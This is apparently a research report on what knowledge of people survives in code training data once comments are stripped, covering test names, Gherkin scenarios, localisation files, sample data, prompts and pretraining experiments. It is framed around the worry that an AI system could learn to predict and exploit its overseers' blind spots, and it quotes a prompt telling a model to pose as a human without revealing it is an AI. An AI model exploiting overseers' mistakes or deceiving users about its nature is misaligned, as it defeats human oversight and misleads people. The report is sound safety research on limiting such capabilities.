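*Characterizing Transaction-Reverting Statements in Ethereum Smart Contracts* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to counting exception messages about age, consent or payment, though none of these studies does so. Smart contracts are programs stored on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), and they often manage valuable assets. When a check in a contract fails, the contract cancels the transaction and may return a text explanation.

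Liu and colleagues gathered 3,866 contracts containing 67,770 such checks and randomly sampled 382 of the checks. Two of the researchers read the sampled checks and classified the 435 conditions in them. Of these conditions, 65 (14.9%) tested whether an address, usually the sender's, was authorised, and 128 (29.4%) tested whether a number was within a range.

Of the messages they quote, "Stake amount must not be zero." is about a number, while "CEO Only" is a rule about who may act. The same contract has matching checks for the chief operating officer and the chief financial officer. "CEO Only" conveys a fact about society, that companies have a chief executive who may do things others may not. The condition next to the message compares the sender with a variable called `ceo`, so this fact would remain in the code if the string were removed.

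The 14.9% figure is probably too high as an estimate of the share of messages about who may do what. Liu and colleagues classified the conditions, not the wording, and some checks have no message. The address may also belong to another program, as in one of their examples, where the contract accepts a call only from another contract. The share could be even lower in a typical program, where permissions presumably matter less than in software that guards money.

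Even messages written for users may never reach them. *Truffle tests for free* (2019) describes a contract that gives the reason "Project not started" when somebody tries to use it too early. None of the blockchain viewing tools showed that reason, or a meaningful message for any of the 2,193 failed transactions in the study's sample. Training data that included the contract's source code would still contain the message.

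### Messages that anticipate a mistake

Some error messages contain a guess about what the person did wrong. Recent versions of Python show "invalid syntax. Perhaps you forgot a comma?" for certain errors, and suggest a similar name when one is misspelled. The people who wrote these messages had to know which mistakes programmers commonly make, and how the typed code differs from what the programmer meant to type.

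Such hints are relevant to Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about systems that can predict their overseers' mistakes. Programmers check an AI system's code, and programming tools are full of advice about the mistakes programmers make. A developer who removed every mention of customers and families from a corpus would still leave this advice in.

The mistakes are mostly small, though, such as a forgotten comma, which a machine catches at once. To exploit an overseer, a system would need to know what a reviewer misses in code that runs, and messages about invalid code are little help with that. Warnings about insecure or misleading code might help more, since they describe problems that even a careful reader can miss.

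### Test names

The name of a test can be either a string or an identifier, depending on the framework, the software that finds the tests and runs them. In Jest (for JavaScript) and RSpec (for Ruby), the programmer usually writes the name as a string in ordinary words. In JUnit (for Java), a test is a method marked `@Test`, and in Python it is typically a function whose name begins with `test`, as *Chat-like Asserts Prediction with the Support of Large Language Model* (2024) describes. Here is the same name in Jest and then in pytest, a Python framework:

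```js
test("refuses a stranger who claims to be the widow", () => {
```

```python
def test_refuses_a_stranger_who_claims_to_be_the_widow():
```

A reader learns exactly as much from one as from the other, but a cleaning tool treats them differently:

| After this step | Name in Jest | Name in pytest |
|---|---|---|
| Remove comments | still there | still there |
| Also replace strings | gone | still there |
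| Also replace identifiers | gone | gone |

The 8.5% figure for Java strings leaves out JUnit test names that are written as method names, while a count of JavaScript strings would include Jest test names, which are written as strings. JavaScript could therefore appear to contain more human-readable text than Java even if programmers in both languages wrote the same test names.

Real test names tend to be plainer than the one about the widow, and the three examples here all describe software rather than a person. *Generating REST API Tests With Descriptive Names* (2025) describes a common pattern in which the function under test is followed by the expected result, as in `testStartClientSession_success`. A name may also include the starting conditions or a description of the situation. Other real examples are `testUnsupportedAtomSpecialChar`, from GreenMail, and `initializeAgainTest`, which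 accompanies a fax program in *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*.

Wu and Clause (2020) observe in *A Pattern-based Approach to Detect and Improve Non-descriptive Test Names* that unit tests often lack descriptive names. They built a tool to find the uninformative ones and evaluated it on 34,352 JUnit tests. According to *Using Grammar Patterns to Interpret Test Method Name Evolution* (2021), the tool extracts an action, an expected outcome and a scenario from both the name and the body of a test, then compares them.

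The same overview describes NameAssist, a tool that names a test by analysing its statements. As with log messages, if a program can produce the name from the code, the name probably adds little information to the code.

A test name can still show what the programmer intended when the code leaves that unclear. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) measured how well a language model judged whether the checks in a test were correct. The model was much better at recognising correct checks when the tests had names like those developers write. Its explanations cited words such as `shouldFail`.

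The "should" in `shouldFail` expresses an intention, so the model was using information about what somebody wanted, though only that a particular function should reject a particular input. To use this information, the model needed only to link `shouldFail` with checks that expect an error, which it could do without any idea of the programmer as a person.

The naming studies mostly cover tests written as methods. Test names in Jest and RSpec are strings, which can contain spaces and apostrophes. This probably encourages programmers to write fuller sentences, so the results may not apply to these names. The studies also assess whether a name describes its test, which it can do without mentioning anyone.

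### Tests written in plain English

Some teams write their tests in Gherkin, a notation meant to be readable by colleagues who don't program. Each test is a scenario made up of steps, which begin with words such as Given (the situation), When (the action) and Then (the expected result). An invented scenario for the account-closing program might look like this:

```gherkin
# Agreed with the legal team in March
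Scenario: A stranger asks to close a dead customer's account
  Given a customer who has died
  And a stranger who claims to be the widow
  When the stranger asks to close the account
  Then the account stays open
```

Only the first line is a comment. *From Law to Gherkin* (2025) lists the hash sign as Gherkin's comment marker, so a tool that follows Gherkin's rules deletes that line and leaves the whole story. Replacing strings does not remove the story either, because the steps are not in quotation marks.

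A second copy of each step usually exists in the program's own code. When the test runs, software such as Cucumber takes a step, ignores the opening keyword and looks for a matching pattern among the functions that carry out the steps. In JavaScript, the function for the second step would begin like this:

```js
Given("a stranger who claims to be the widow", () => {
```

The test code's copy of a scenario sentence is a string literal. If a tool replaces it with a placeholder but leaves the scenario file alone, the step no longer matches anything and the test can't run. A developer who trains a model only on files in ordinary programming languages would leave out the scenario files but still include many of their sentences, because the test code repeats them as patterns.

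For *Déjà Vu at Scale* (2026), Mughal, Fatima and Bilal collected 23,667 Gherkin files from 347 public repositories. The files contained 1,113,616 steps with a median length of 42 characters, about seven or eight words. At that length, the steps total roughly eight million words.

Most of that text is repetition. Mughal and colleagues found that 80.2% of the steps were extra copies of a step elsewhere in the collection, leaving about 220,000 different ones. Large projects raise that percentage. Of the 347 repositories, 25 held 72% of all the steps, and one of those held 16%. In the median repository, 58.6% of the steps were duplicates.

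The commonest steps have little to do with people:

| Step | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| "the response status is 200 OK" (with close variants) | 20,737 |
| "the request is sent" | 16,815 |
| "I use an authentication token" | 5,880 |

All three steps are about programs exchanging messages over the web. The "I" who uses an authentication token is also a program, though a person may be operating it. Ranking steps by how often they occur favours this kind, because thousands of tests need the same request and response. A step about a widow might occur only once, so it would be among the 220,000 different steps but far from the top of the list. Mughal and colleagues looked for duplicates and did not sort the steps by subject, so their figures don't show how many are about people.

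Some projects that use Gherkin deal with the public. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) selected eight projects, including three systems for online shops and a service for online petitions. Tests for such software probably cover who may sign a petition, or what happens to an order if the payment fails. *From Law to Gherkin* uses language models to turn food-safety regulations into scenarios. If companies adopted that practice, their repositories would contain whole passages of law as tests, and with them many facts about what society requires.

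Among the kinds of text that programmers write for each other, Gherkin is the richest source of statements about people, because every scenario can include characters who want things and act. But each scenario predicts only what the software will do. The When step supplies the person's action, and the Then step gives the program's response. *PICKLES* (2026), which presents a framework for writing such tests, includes an example in which a user with 100 euros in the bank withdraws 20 and has 80 left. A model could learn from it what a cash machine does after a withdrawal, but not why the user wanted the money or whether they would withdraw more later.

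## What do interface text, localisation files, sample data and prompts say?

Programmers write log messages and test names mostly for other programmers. They also write interface text for users, create sample data about invented customers and patients, and write prompts to instruct language models on how to deal with real customers and patients. This text is more often about people than log messages and test names are, and nearly all of it remains after comments are removed.

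### Interface text

Most interface text is as plain as "Save" or "Page 2 of 7", but some of it depends on a guess about the person reading it. The examples below are invented, though most readers will have seen similar ones.

| Text | What the writer assumed |
|---|---|
| "Forgot your password?" | People forget passwords and look for help where they got stuck |
| "Delete this album? You can't undo this." | People click the wrong thing and regret it |
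| "Only 2 left at this price" | People hurry when something is scarce |
| "No thanks, I prefer paying full price" | People avoid a choice that makes them look foolish |

The last two are meant to change what the reader does. Designers call the last one "confirmshaming". It is mildly manipulative, and manipulation is the kind of skill that worries Kumar and Garrabrant. A corpus that includes online shops probably contains many examples of confirmshaming.

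The corpus would rarely show whether the wording worked. A shop's repository contains the button's text, but the record of who clicked it is usually in a separate database. A model could learn that shops use such wording and on which pages, but the only evidence that the wording is effective would be how common it is. That evidence is weak because shops copy each other.

On web pages, most interface text is between tags, as in `<button>Close account</button>`, rather than in comments or strings, so a tool that removes HTML comments leaves it in place. The developers of some code models have deliberately chosen pages with plenty of this text. *StarCoder* (2023) describes a model whose developers, the open research collaboration BigCode, kept an HTML file only if its visible text was at least 100 characters long and made up at least 20% of the file.

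*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a similar filter. The training data for the largest StarCoder 2 model included 99 GB of HTML, so roughly 20 GB or more must be visible text. At six bytes per English word, that is over three billion words, about thirty times the 105 million tokens in the strings of the Java corpus. Much of this text is probably documentation and blog posts, which the filter doesn't separate from interface text.

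The same training data includes 244 GB of Markdown, the format programmers use for "read me" files and other documentation. That is more than any programming language in the paper's comparison of 32 popular file types. The first StarCoder model also trained on 54 GB of discussions from GitHub's issue pages, where people report faults and argue about them. Neither is source code in the sense used here, and a developer who wanted only source code would exclude both. Removing the comments from such a corpus would not remove this text.

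### How a program finds a translated message

In gettext, a long-established translation system, an entry in a localisation file might look like this:

```po
# Shown to relatives. Keep the tone formal.
msgid "We are sorry for your loss."
msgstr "Nous vous présentons nos condoléances."
```

The program contains the English sentence inside a call such as `_("We are sorry for your loss.")`. When a French user opens the page, the call looks in the French messages for an entry whose `msgid` matches the sentence exactly and returns the `msgstr` below it. If no entry matches, the user sees the English sentence.

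A comment remover that supports the format deletes the first line, which is a note to translators, and leaves both sentences. Many translation files are in JSON, a data format that has no comments, so there is nothing to remove.

In Android apps, the code instead looks up each message by an identifier such as `R.string.condolence`. The English sentence is in `strings.xml`, and the French one is in a file of the same name in another folder. The app's Java files may therefore contain hardly any interface sentences.

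### What translations reveal about people

Much of the information in a localisation file is grammatical. English needs two forms of a noun for counting, while Polish software needs three: "1 plik" (one file), "2 pliki" and "5 plików". The choice depends on the last digits, so 22 takes the same form as 2, but 12 takes the same form as 5. A gettext file has a formula for this rule at the top, followed by three versions of each message. A model could learn from it how to count files in Polish, which is purely knowledge of the language.

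Gender involves some facts about society as well. A widely used message format lets a translator write:

```text
{gender, select, female {She} male {He} other {They}} sent you a photo.
```

A reader could learn from this line that English speakers choose a pronoun by a person's gender and use "they" for everyone else. In the French version of the message "You are signed in", the word for "signed in" also changes with the reader's gender, so translators often write "connecté(e)" to cover both forms.

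Forms of address depend on the relationship between writer and reader. A German translator has to choose between "Gib dein Passwort ein" and "Geben Sie Ihr Passwort ein", which both mean "Enter your password". The first suits a friend or child, and the second a stranger or customer. WordPress, a program for building websites, offers separate informal and formal German translations.

The choice between formal and informal address reflects a judgement about how users expect a firm to treat them, so it comes closer to a model of humans than plurals do. But a translation team normally makes this choice once for a whole program, so a language model could find variation only by comparing programs. It might learn only that banks use "Sie" and games use "du".

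Software also has to follow each country's date conventions, and usually gets the rules from a shared library. The week starts on Monday in France, on Sunday in the United States and on Saturday in Egypt. Japan has a calendar that numbers years by the emperor's reign, so programmers had to add a new era when a new emperor took the throne in 2019. Readers can learn facts about society from these rules, but very little about what anyone wants or believes.

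### How much localisation text there is

Localisation files can contain a lot of text. According to OPUS, a public collection of texts paired with their translations, one part of the collection comes from the localisation files of KDE4, a version of the KDE desktop software for Linux. Hugging Face lists that part at 60.75 million tokens and 8.89 million sentence fragments in 92 languages, or about seven tokens per fragment.

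This text, from one family of programs, has more than half as many tokens as the strings of 14,436 Java projects. Most of it repeats the same content in different languages. Divided evenly among 92 languages, it comes to about 660,000 tokens each, roughly the length of six or seven novels. The other 91 versions would give a model many examples of translation, but probably few new facts about people.

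OPUS also has collections from GNOME, another Linux desktop, and from the operating system Ubuntu. ELRC-SHARE's *Ubuntu*, a related set for English and Icelandic, contains 10,572 pairs of messages. At KDE's average message length, that would be about 72,000 tokens in each language.

These collections are small compared with other translated text. *OPUS* (Tiedemann, 2016) reports over 28 billion tokens in its whole collection, of which the KDE4 files would be about 0.2%. These collections also come from desktop software, where most messages are presumably about files, windows and printers. Localisation files from shops, banks and dating apps would contain more about people, but those companies often keep their code private.

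### Which localisation files reach a training corpus

Localisation text matters only if developers train models on the files that contain it, and their choices of files have differed. *The Stack* (2022), BigCode's first large corpus, excluded file extensions for images, archives, logs and tables of data, but no common localisation type. StarCoder's developers then selected 86 of that corpus's 358 programming languages. For The Stack v2, volunteers reviewed about 1,000 file extensions and rejected 130 as poor training data.

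| File type | StarCoder | The Stack v2 |
|---|---|---|
| gettext translations (`.po`) | not selected | not among the exclusions |
| gettext templates (`.pot`) | not selected | excluded |
| Java messages (`.properties`) | not selected | excluded |
| Microsoft .NET messages (`.resx`) | not selected | excluded |
| Android messages (`.xml`) | not selected | not among the exclusions |
| JSON and YAML | files of 50 to 5,000 characters, cut to 1 GB for each format | files of up to 512 lines |

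A `.pot` file contains the original messages with blanks for the translations, and a `.po` file contains the completed translations. A list of file types on Hugging Face includes both under "Gettext Catalog", but the exclusions for The Stack v2 name only `.pot`, so the corpus may still contain the `.po` files.

StarCoder's developers limited JSON and YAML so that the model would learn the formats without memorising the data. Their filters removed 98% of the JSON by volume before they cut the rest to 1 GB. The limits in both projects favour small programs. For example, The Stack v2 would keep the interface text of a small online shop but lose that of a large one, because a translation file with one message per line would exceed the 512-line limit at about 500 messages.

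StarCoder's developers also removed files that began like XML from the data for nearly every language. This would have removed translation files for Qt, a toolkit for desktop programs, from the TypeScript data. Those files are XML but end in `.ts`, as TypeScript files do, and files in StarCoder's corpus were sorted by extension.

The Stack v2 left out some richer records of people talking, including e-mails, chat logs and two film subtitle formats. The volunteers were judging quality, so any reduction in what a model could learn about people was a side effect. Nothing suggests that later projects would make the same choices. RefineCode, the corpus described in *OpenCoder* (2024), sorts 607 languages into code, data and text, where text means files that are mostly natural language.

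Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, based on GitHub as of August 2025, has 15.9 TB of training data in 713 languages. A developer who wanted to exclude localisation text would have to recheck the file types for each new version.

### Invented people

Software that stores records about people needs some people to test it on. Programmers often make them up:

```json
{"name": "Maria Lopez", "age": 34, "job": "nurse",
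 "bio": "Mother of two. Always tired, never late."}
```

The record contains facts about human life, such as that people have jobs and children. Its last four words make sense to a reader who knows that parents of small children sleep badly and that some people take pride in being reliable anyway. Removing comments would leave the whole record in place, because JSON has no comments.

Many programmers instead use a library called Faker, which makes up a suitable value when the program runs a call such as `fake.name()` or `fake.address()`. The project's own code then contains the call but no name. The names are in Faker's repository, in separate lists for different countries. A corpus that included that repository would show which first names Germans give to girls and how an address looks in Japan.

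Handwritten records may reflect assumptions about society that generated records don't. Faker normally chooses a name and a job independently, so whether Maria is a nurse or a crane operator doesn't depend on how many women do either job. A programmer who invents a nurse is likely to think of a woman's name first. A model trained on enough handwritten records could learn such associations, which are beliefs about people and may be wrong.

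File filters remove some of this material. Both The Stack and The Stack v2 exclude CSV files, a common format for tables of records. Both datasets keep SQL, the language of database commands, and StarCoder 2's training data included 36 GB of it. An SQL command that adds Maria Lopez to a table of customers usually contains her name as a string literal.

StarCoder 2's developers also added sample data themselves. Their corpus includes notebooks (documents that mix code and notes) from Kaggle, a site for data analysts. For 8.6% of these notebooks, the developers were able to download the data that the notebook used, and they placed four rows of it at the beginning. Rows taken from data about people would contain information about those people.

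### Real people

Some names in code belong to real people. *IntelliCode Compose* (2020), a paper on a code completion tool, lists string literals, comments and configuration files as places where people accidentally leave sensitive information.

StarCoder's developers paid 1,399 people in 35 countries to mark personal information in about 12,000 files, each around 50 lines long. The annotators found 22,950 items. The table shows the three kinds of personal information that the project divided by context.

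| Item | In a licence header | Placeholder | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 3,105 | 318 | 2,477 |
| E-mail address | 3,141 | 1,407 | 5,470 |
| Username | 503 | 328 | 780 |

The rest were network addresses, ID numbers, passwords, access keys and 287 ambiguous cases.

Licence headers are normally comments, so removing comments would delete most of the 6,749 items in the first column. That leaves 10,780 names, e-mail addresses and usernames. The project's categories don't separate strings from comments, and many of these items could also be in comments, such as a note crediting a function's author. The figures therefore set only a loose upper limit on how many were in strings.

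They also overstate how common personal information is. The researchers chose 7,100 of the files because automatic tools had flagged them as likely to contain it. The earlier benchmark in *SantaCoder* (2023) has the same limitation, since its 400 files came from a set of 4,000 after similar filtering.

Names and e-mail addresses contain little information about how people think, so removing them is not evidence that a model can't learn this from the remaining text. Before training, StarCoder's developers replaced the names they detected with a marker. Doing this to "Dear Maria Lopez, we are sorry for your loss" would protect Maria Lopez's privacy, but a model could still learn from the rest of the sentence, including the custom of offering condolences.

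Existing tools for replacing personal names may also miss names that remain after comments are removed. *CIDR* (2026), which presents a collection of code from companies, describes a tool that replaces personal names in comments, docstrings and commit messages (notes that programmers attach to changes). Comment removal would already delete most of that text, and the description doesn't mention other strings.

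### Prompts

A prompt is text that tells a language model what to do. Programmers who build a language model into a product often write the prompt once and store it as a string. The program adds the customer's question and sends both to the model. The firm in the account-closing example might use something like this:

```python
instructions = """You help relatives close the account of a customer who has died.
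They may be upset or angry. Do not argue with them.
Do not mention fees until they ask."""
reply = ask_model(instructions, question)
```

The string describes how bereaved people are likely to feel and gives a tactic for dealing with them. The last line benefits the firm because it relies on some relatives not thinking to ask. A programmer would once have put such reasoning in a comment or a staff handbook, if anywhere. The program now depends on it, so removing comments leaves it in.

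Pister, Paul and colleagues (2024) collected prompts for *PromptSet* from Python files on GitHub that used any of four libraries for working with language models. They downloaded 93,142 of an estimated 153,000 such files. Their software used Tree-sitter, the parser also used in Buzatu's study, to extract strings passed to a language model and any variable whose name contained "prompt" or "template". When a program built a prompt from several pieces, the software tried to join them.

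By January 2024 the collection held 61,448 different prompts from 20,598 repositories. The software missed some prompts. Of 200 files checked after it had found nothing in them, 36 contained prompts. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), which used the same collection to study how prompts change over time, reports that many entries were incomplete and some were only a few words long.

In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) made a cleaner collection of 57,640 different prompts. They looked for two common ways of passing a prompt to a model, followed variables across files to recover the full text, and discarded results with no readable content. The searches in the two studies were different, so the slightly lower total doesn't mean that prompts became rarer. Both studies covered only public Python code.

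Prompts often begin by giving the model a role. One in PromptSet starts "You are a wizard shop owner", followed by a slot for the owner's name. Basmov and colleagues divided their prompts into 394,875 separate instructions, of which 8.1% (about 32,000) specified a role. That is a little over one for every two prompts. A language model labelled the instructions, and a human check of 100 prompts found about 90% of these labels correct.

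One of the prompts they quote has a model play "the confident, suggestive, independent girl Sophia, without ever hinting that you are an AI". Besides describing a personality, it requires the model to keep somebody believing something false, which makes sense only if that person would react differently to the truth. None of the log messages or test names in the earlier studies comes as close to being material for a model that manipulates people.

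Sophia is not typical of the collection, in which the most common tasks were answering questions, generating text, extracting information and summarising. The most copied prompt, with 580 copies before Basmov and colleagues removed duplicates, is an instruction to answer from a supplied text and to say so when the answer isn't there. Descriptions of people seem most likely in prompts about education, healthcare, human resources, personal development and customer support. At most 18% of the prompts had any of those five labels, and many of those may contain nothing about how people feel.

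Prompts also contain information about the people who supervise AI systems. About 31% of the prompts in the collection tell the model not to do something, such as make its answers too long. Basmov and colleagues see these instructions as evidence of which model habits people are trying to correct. A system trained on thousands of them could learn what developers object to, and perhaps what they check for. This information is closer to Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about overseers than text shown to customers is, although a list of rules doesn't show which violations a developer would miss.

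Some prompts are docstrings. A feature of LangChain, one of the four libraries, sends a function's docstring to the language model as a description of what the function does. Pister and colleagues found 1,425 uses of this feature and a related one. Removing docstrings would delete those descriptions but leave prompts stored in ordinary strings.

Newer corpora probably contain many more prompts. The Stack v2 uses a copy of GitHub's code from September 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, whereas The Stack v3 dates from August 2025. The Stack v2 would also have dropped some prompts that programmers keep in separate text files, such as `prompt.txt`, because it kept text files only if they had certain names, such as "readme" or "notes".

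### Weighing this text against the logs

Log messages are numerous, but in the infrastructure software that researchers have studied, they are mostly about machines, and much of their wording is often predictable from similar code nearby. Prompts and interface messages, by contrast, can add information about people that a model couldn't get from the surrounding code. For example, a function that closes an account doesn't imply that a relative may be angry or that the firm should offer condolences.

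By a rough calculation, prompts could contain as much text about people as a much larger body of ordinary strings. If the prompts collected by Basmov and colleagues average 100 words, they contain about 5.8 million words. If a fifth of those words describe somebody's role, feelings or likely behaviour, that is over a million. The strings in all 14,436 Java projects would contain about the same amount if 1% of their tokens depended on somebody's motives or beliefs.

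Both percentages are guesses, and the prompts come from a search across GitHub rather than a random sample of projects. If only 1% of the words in the prompts described a person, they would contribute fewer than 60,000 words. Reading a few hundred randomly chosen prompts from the public collection would narrow the range considerably.

Web pages could outweigh both. If 0.1% of the three billion or more words in StarCoder 2's HTML depended on a guess about the reader, that would be at least three million words. A developer trying to limit what a model learns about people should therefore examine the HTML and the prompts before the log messages.

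## Could a model learn about people from this text?

No one appears to have published an experiment that trained a model on code without comments and then tested what it knew about people. The nearest studies test something else, such as logic, or use code that still has its comments. Judging from these studies, a model would probably learn some English from the leftover text and, given enough of it, a patchy collection of facts. There is hardly any evidence on whether it would form a model of humans.

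### The closest experiment

In *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage*, Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on about 200 million tokens of Python, mainly using the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). They trained one model on unchanged code. For another, they parsed each file into a tree, which discards comments, then deleted any string that stood alone as a statement and turned the tree back into code. This removes docstrings but keeps other strings. In their sample program, which looks for similar images, the surviving strings are "remove", "update_std" and "continue".

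They made two more versions in which they also changed the names. One shuffled the names within each file, so the English words remained but in the wrong places. The other replaced each name with eight random characters.

The main test gave the model some facts and a hypothesis in English. After three solved examples, the model had to answer PROVED, DISPROVED or UNKNOWN.

| Python used for training | Share of correct answers |
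|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.34 |
| Comments and docstrings removed | 0.23 |
| Names shuffled as well | 0.00 |
| Names replaced with random characters instead | 0.00 |

Guessing among three answers would score about 0.33, so even the best model showed no sign of logical reasoning. The scores mainly reflect how often a model gave one of the three permitted answers. If the comment-free model was also guessing, it gave a permitted answer about two-thirds of the time, so it could often copy a format from an English prompt even though it had never seen a comment.

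With random names, the corpus contained almost no English except the remaining strings and keywords such as `if`, and the model failed completely. That suggests the strings could not replace the names as a source of usable English, at least in a corpus this small. But random characters also split into many odd tokens, and training heavily on those might be enough to make a model fail. Each version had only one training run.

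Uchiyama and colleagues chose tests that need no common sense or knowledge of the world, so their results don't directly measure knowledge of people. They also ran GLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, but they used the models trained on unmodified data.

Several newer studies are less useful here because they remove comments at a later stage of training. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 120,000 programming exercises with the comments removed and tested the models' general knowledge, among other things, but the models had already learned from ordinary text. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026), models given extra training on code without comments still fixed more bugs when the test code had comments, presumably because they had learned to read comments earlier.

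*Comparing the Pre-trained Models of Source Code by Re-pre-training* (2026) repeats the first stage of training with and without natural language, but reports results for software tasks. In one comparison, the model that was best at writing code from English descriptions had no natural language in its first stage. It may have learned the English it needed when it later trained on that task.

### Models that learn from both code and text

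Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, varied the amount of code in a pretraining corpus and measured the effect on other abilities. They trained five models of 374 million parameters on each mixture to allow for chance. In one setting, code replaced ordinary web text. In the other, they kept 132 billion tokens of web text and added as many as 132 billion tokens of code.

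In both settings, more code lowered scores on a test of general knowledge and on one called Implicatures. In one Implicatures item, a person asks another whether they are afraid, and the other replies that sharks never attack anybody. The model has to decide whether the reply means yes or no. The correct answer depends on what the speaker intends, so the test comes close to measuring how well a model understands people.

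At the proportion found in Java before comment removal, 132 billion tokens of code would contain over seven billion tokens of strings and far more tokens of comments. Whatever the model learned from this text did not make up for the effect of the added code. But this is weak evidence about a model trained only on code, because 132 billion tokens of web text already contain most of what the strings could teach a model about people.

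Petty and colleagues note that code contains natural language in comments and strings, and they leave the removal of comments to future work. They suspect that pairing code with an English description may be important for abilities outside programming.

*The Magic Correlations* (2026), a more recent study, found a different pattern. As the share of code rose, models with about a billion parameters did worse on two physical common-sense tests, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.77, but their scores tended to rise on SIQA, a test about everyday social situations, with a correlation of +0.51. A correlation measures how consistently scores rise, so even a tiny improvement can produce a high one. The paper's explanation is that code helps with abstract logic, which is different from teaching the model about people. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that code always makes a model worse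 at social questions.

### Models trained mostly or only on code

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens, varying the share of code from none to all. They tested the models' world knowledge with trivia-style questions. As Petty and colleagues describe the results, scores fell as the share of code increased.

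In another part of the study, one model was trained first on 200 billion tokens of code and markup, then on another 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. The paper compares it with a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text, and with a "balanced" model whose first stage was half code and half text.

The reported figures for world knowledge conflict. One comparison puts the balanced model 21% ahead of the model that started with code, but comparisons with a third model imply a lead of only 4%. The model that started with code did about 14% worse than the text-only model if the 21% is right, and about as well as it if the 4% is right. Equal performance would be surprising, since the model that started with code saw less than half as much text. It could mean that the code supplied some of the missing knowledge, or that the text-only model learned little that these questions test from its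 second 200 billion tokens of text.

Neither explanation would isolate the effect of leftover text. The code came from The Stack, where files normally still contain their comments and docstrings. A fifth of the data in the code-first stage was markup, which Aryabumi and colleagues define to include Markdown and HTML.

The same difficulty affects the best evidence that a code model can learn about people. *StarCoder* reports results on StereoSet, a test that offers three ways to complete a sentence about a person. One fits a stereotype, one goes against it and one is irrelevant. The paper compares StarCoderBase, the version before extra training on Python, with LLaMA-13B, a general-purpose model of similar size.

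| Result on StereoSet | StarCoderBase | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a relevant completion to an irrelevant one | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| Prefers the stereotype to its opposite | 55.5% | 63.4% |
| The same, for gender only | 58.8% | 66.5% |

A model that chose the stereotype and its opposite equally often would score 50%. StarCoderBase recognised sensible sentences about people nearly as well as the general model did. It had also learned some stereotypes, though they were weaker than the general model's. A developer might well want to exclude these associations.

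But StarCoderBase learned from a lot of prose. About 21% of its data came from Markdown files (9.8%), GitHub discussions (7.1%), and records of changes (4.2%), which include programmers' notes. The comments in the programs added more. The result shows that a model can learn about people from a corpus described as code, but not that error messages and button labels would be enough.

### Small amounts of unintended text

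Studies of foreign-language text in English training data are a better guide to what small amounts of stray text can do. Developers often call a model English-only because they filtered its data for English. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) reports that some of the text in such data was in other languages. Even a share below 1% came to hundreds of millions of tokens in a large corpus. The models could apply what they had learned in English to tasks in those languages, and they did better in the languages they had seen more of.

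*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) studies how PaLM, a large language model from Google, translates by examining the 780 billion tokens of its training data. Of the natural-language training examples, 1.4% contained two languages, and these included over 30 million pairs of translated passages between English and 44 other languages. The study found evidence that this accidental material explained part of smaller models' ability to translate.

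A small percentage of a huge corpus can therefore matter. Strings make up about 7.5% of the tokens in comment-free Java, a larger share than the foreign text did in its corpus. Even if only 1% of those string tokens depended on somebody's motives or beliefs, a trillion-token corpus would contain an amount similar in scale to the foreign text that Blevins and Zettlemoyer found.

The models in those studies, however, had already learned about the world from an enormous amount of English. To answer a question in French, they needed only enough French to connect it with what they knew. A model trained on code would not already have this knowledge about people. It would have to work out from the strings themselves what a widow is and why somebody might pretend to be one. The foreign-language studies are therefore good evidence that leftover text could teach some English, but much weaker evidence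 that it could teach the other two kinds of knowledge.

### Strings that a model learns by heart

Code models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) measured this by trying to extract training data from models. It found that code models memorised less than models trained on natural language, and that larger models memorised more. Extraction finds only some of what a model has memorised, so the measured rates are lower limits.

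*Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) studied the model CodeParrot and its smaller version. The more often something occurred in the training data, the more often it appeared in their output. This suggests that models are most likely to reproduce the leftover text that programs repeat most. The message "Exception writing to internal frame buffer", which occurs 366 times in one file, is a far better candidate than a test name about a widow that occurs once. Polite phrases that thousands of shops and banks use would also be good candidates.

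A model can memorise a sentence such as "We are sorry for your loss" without understanding it. To find out whether it had learned more than the stock phrase, researchers would need to ask it about bereavement in words that never occur near such code.

### Removing a subject from the training data

Some safety researchers filter particular subjects out of training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes doing this for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and modify, so that the safeguards are hard to undo by tampering. The approach is encouraging, but it works best when a filter can recognise the documents that teach a subject, and knowledge about people is spread through documents on nearly every topic.

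Comment removal is also a much cruder filter because it removes comments regardless of their subject. In the Java corpus, the strings left behind would make up about 16% of the original text in comments and strings combined. Suppose comments and strings mention a fact about people at the same rate per word. A fact with 600 mentions would keep about 100, while one with six would keep about one. If a model needs dozens of mentions to learn a fact, it would still learn the common one and probably miss the rare one.

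A model trained on code without comments might therefore learn little about unusual customs but still learn the most familiar ones, such as that people have birthdays, passwords and next of kin. A larger corpus would bring back some of the rare facts. If the corpus grew tenfold, a fact with one remaining mention would have about ten.

### Why 100 million words of strings are not 100 million words of speech

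The strings in the Java corpus came to about 105 million tokens, which is close to the upper limit in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition in which researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a child hears. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the main limits were 10 million and 100 million words. On the organisers' tests, the winning methods outperformed Llama 2, a model trained on far more text.

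Two of the competition's tests, described in *What Should Baby Models Read?* (2024), help show what a model can learn from that much text. BLiMP presents pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, and the model should give the grammatical one a higher probability. EWoK presents pairs of situations, and the model has to judge which outcome is plausible in each.

*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that most entries scored close to 50% on EWoK, the same as guessing, and that the best scored 58.4%. The organisers conclude that current systems do not learn world knowledge from 100 million words, but add that the corpus many teams used may not contain the knowledge that EWoK tests.

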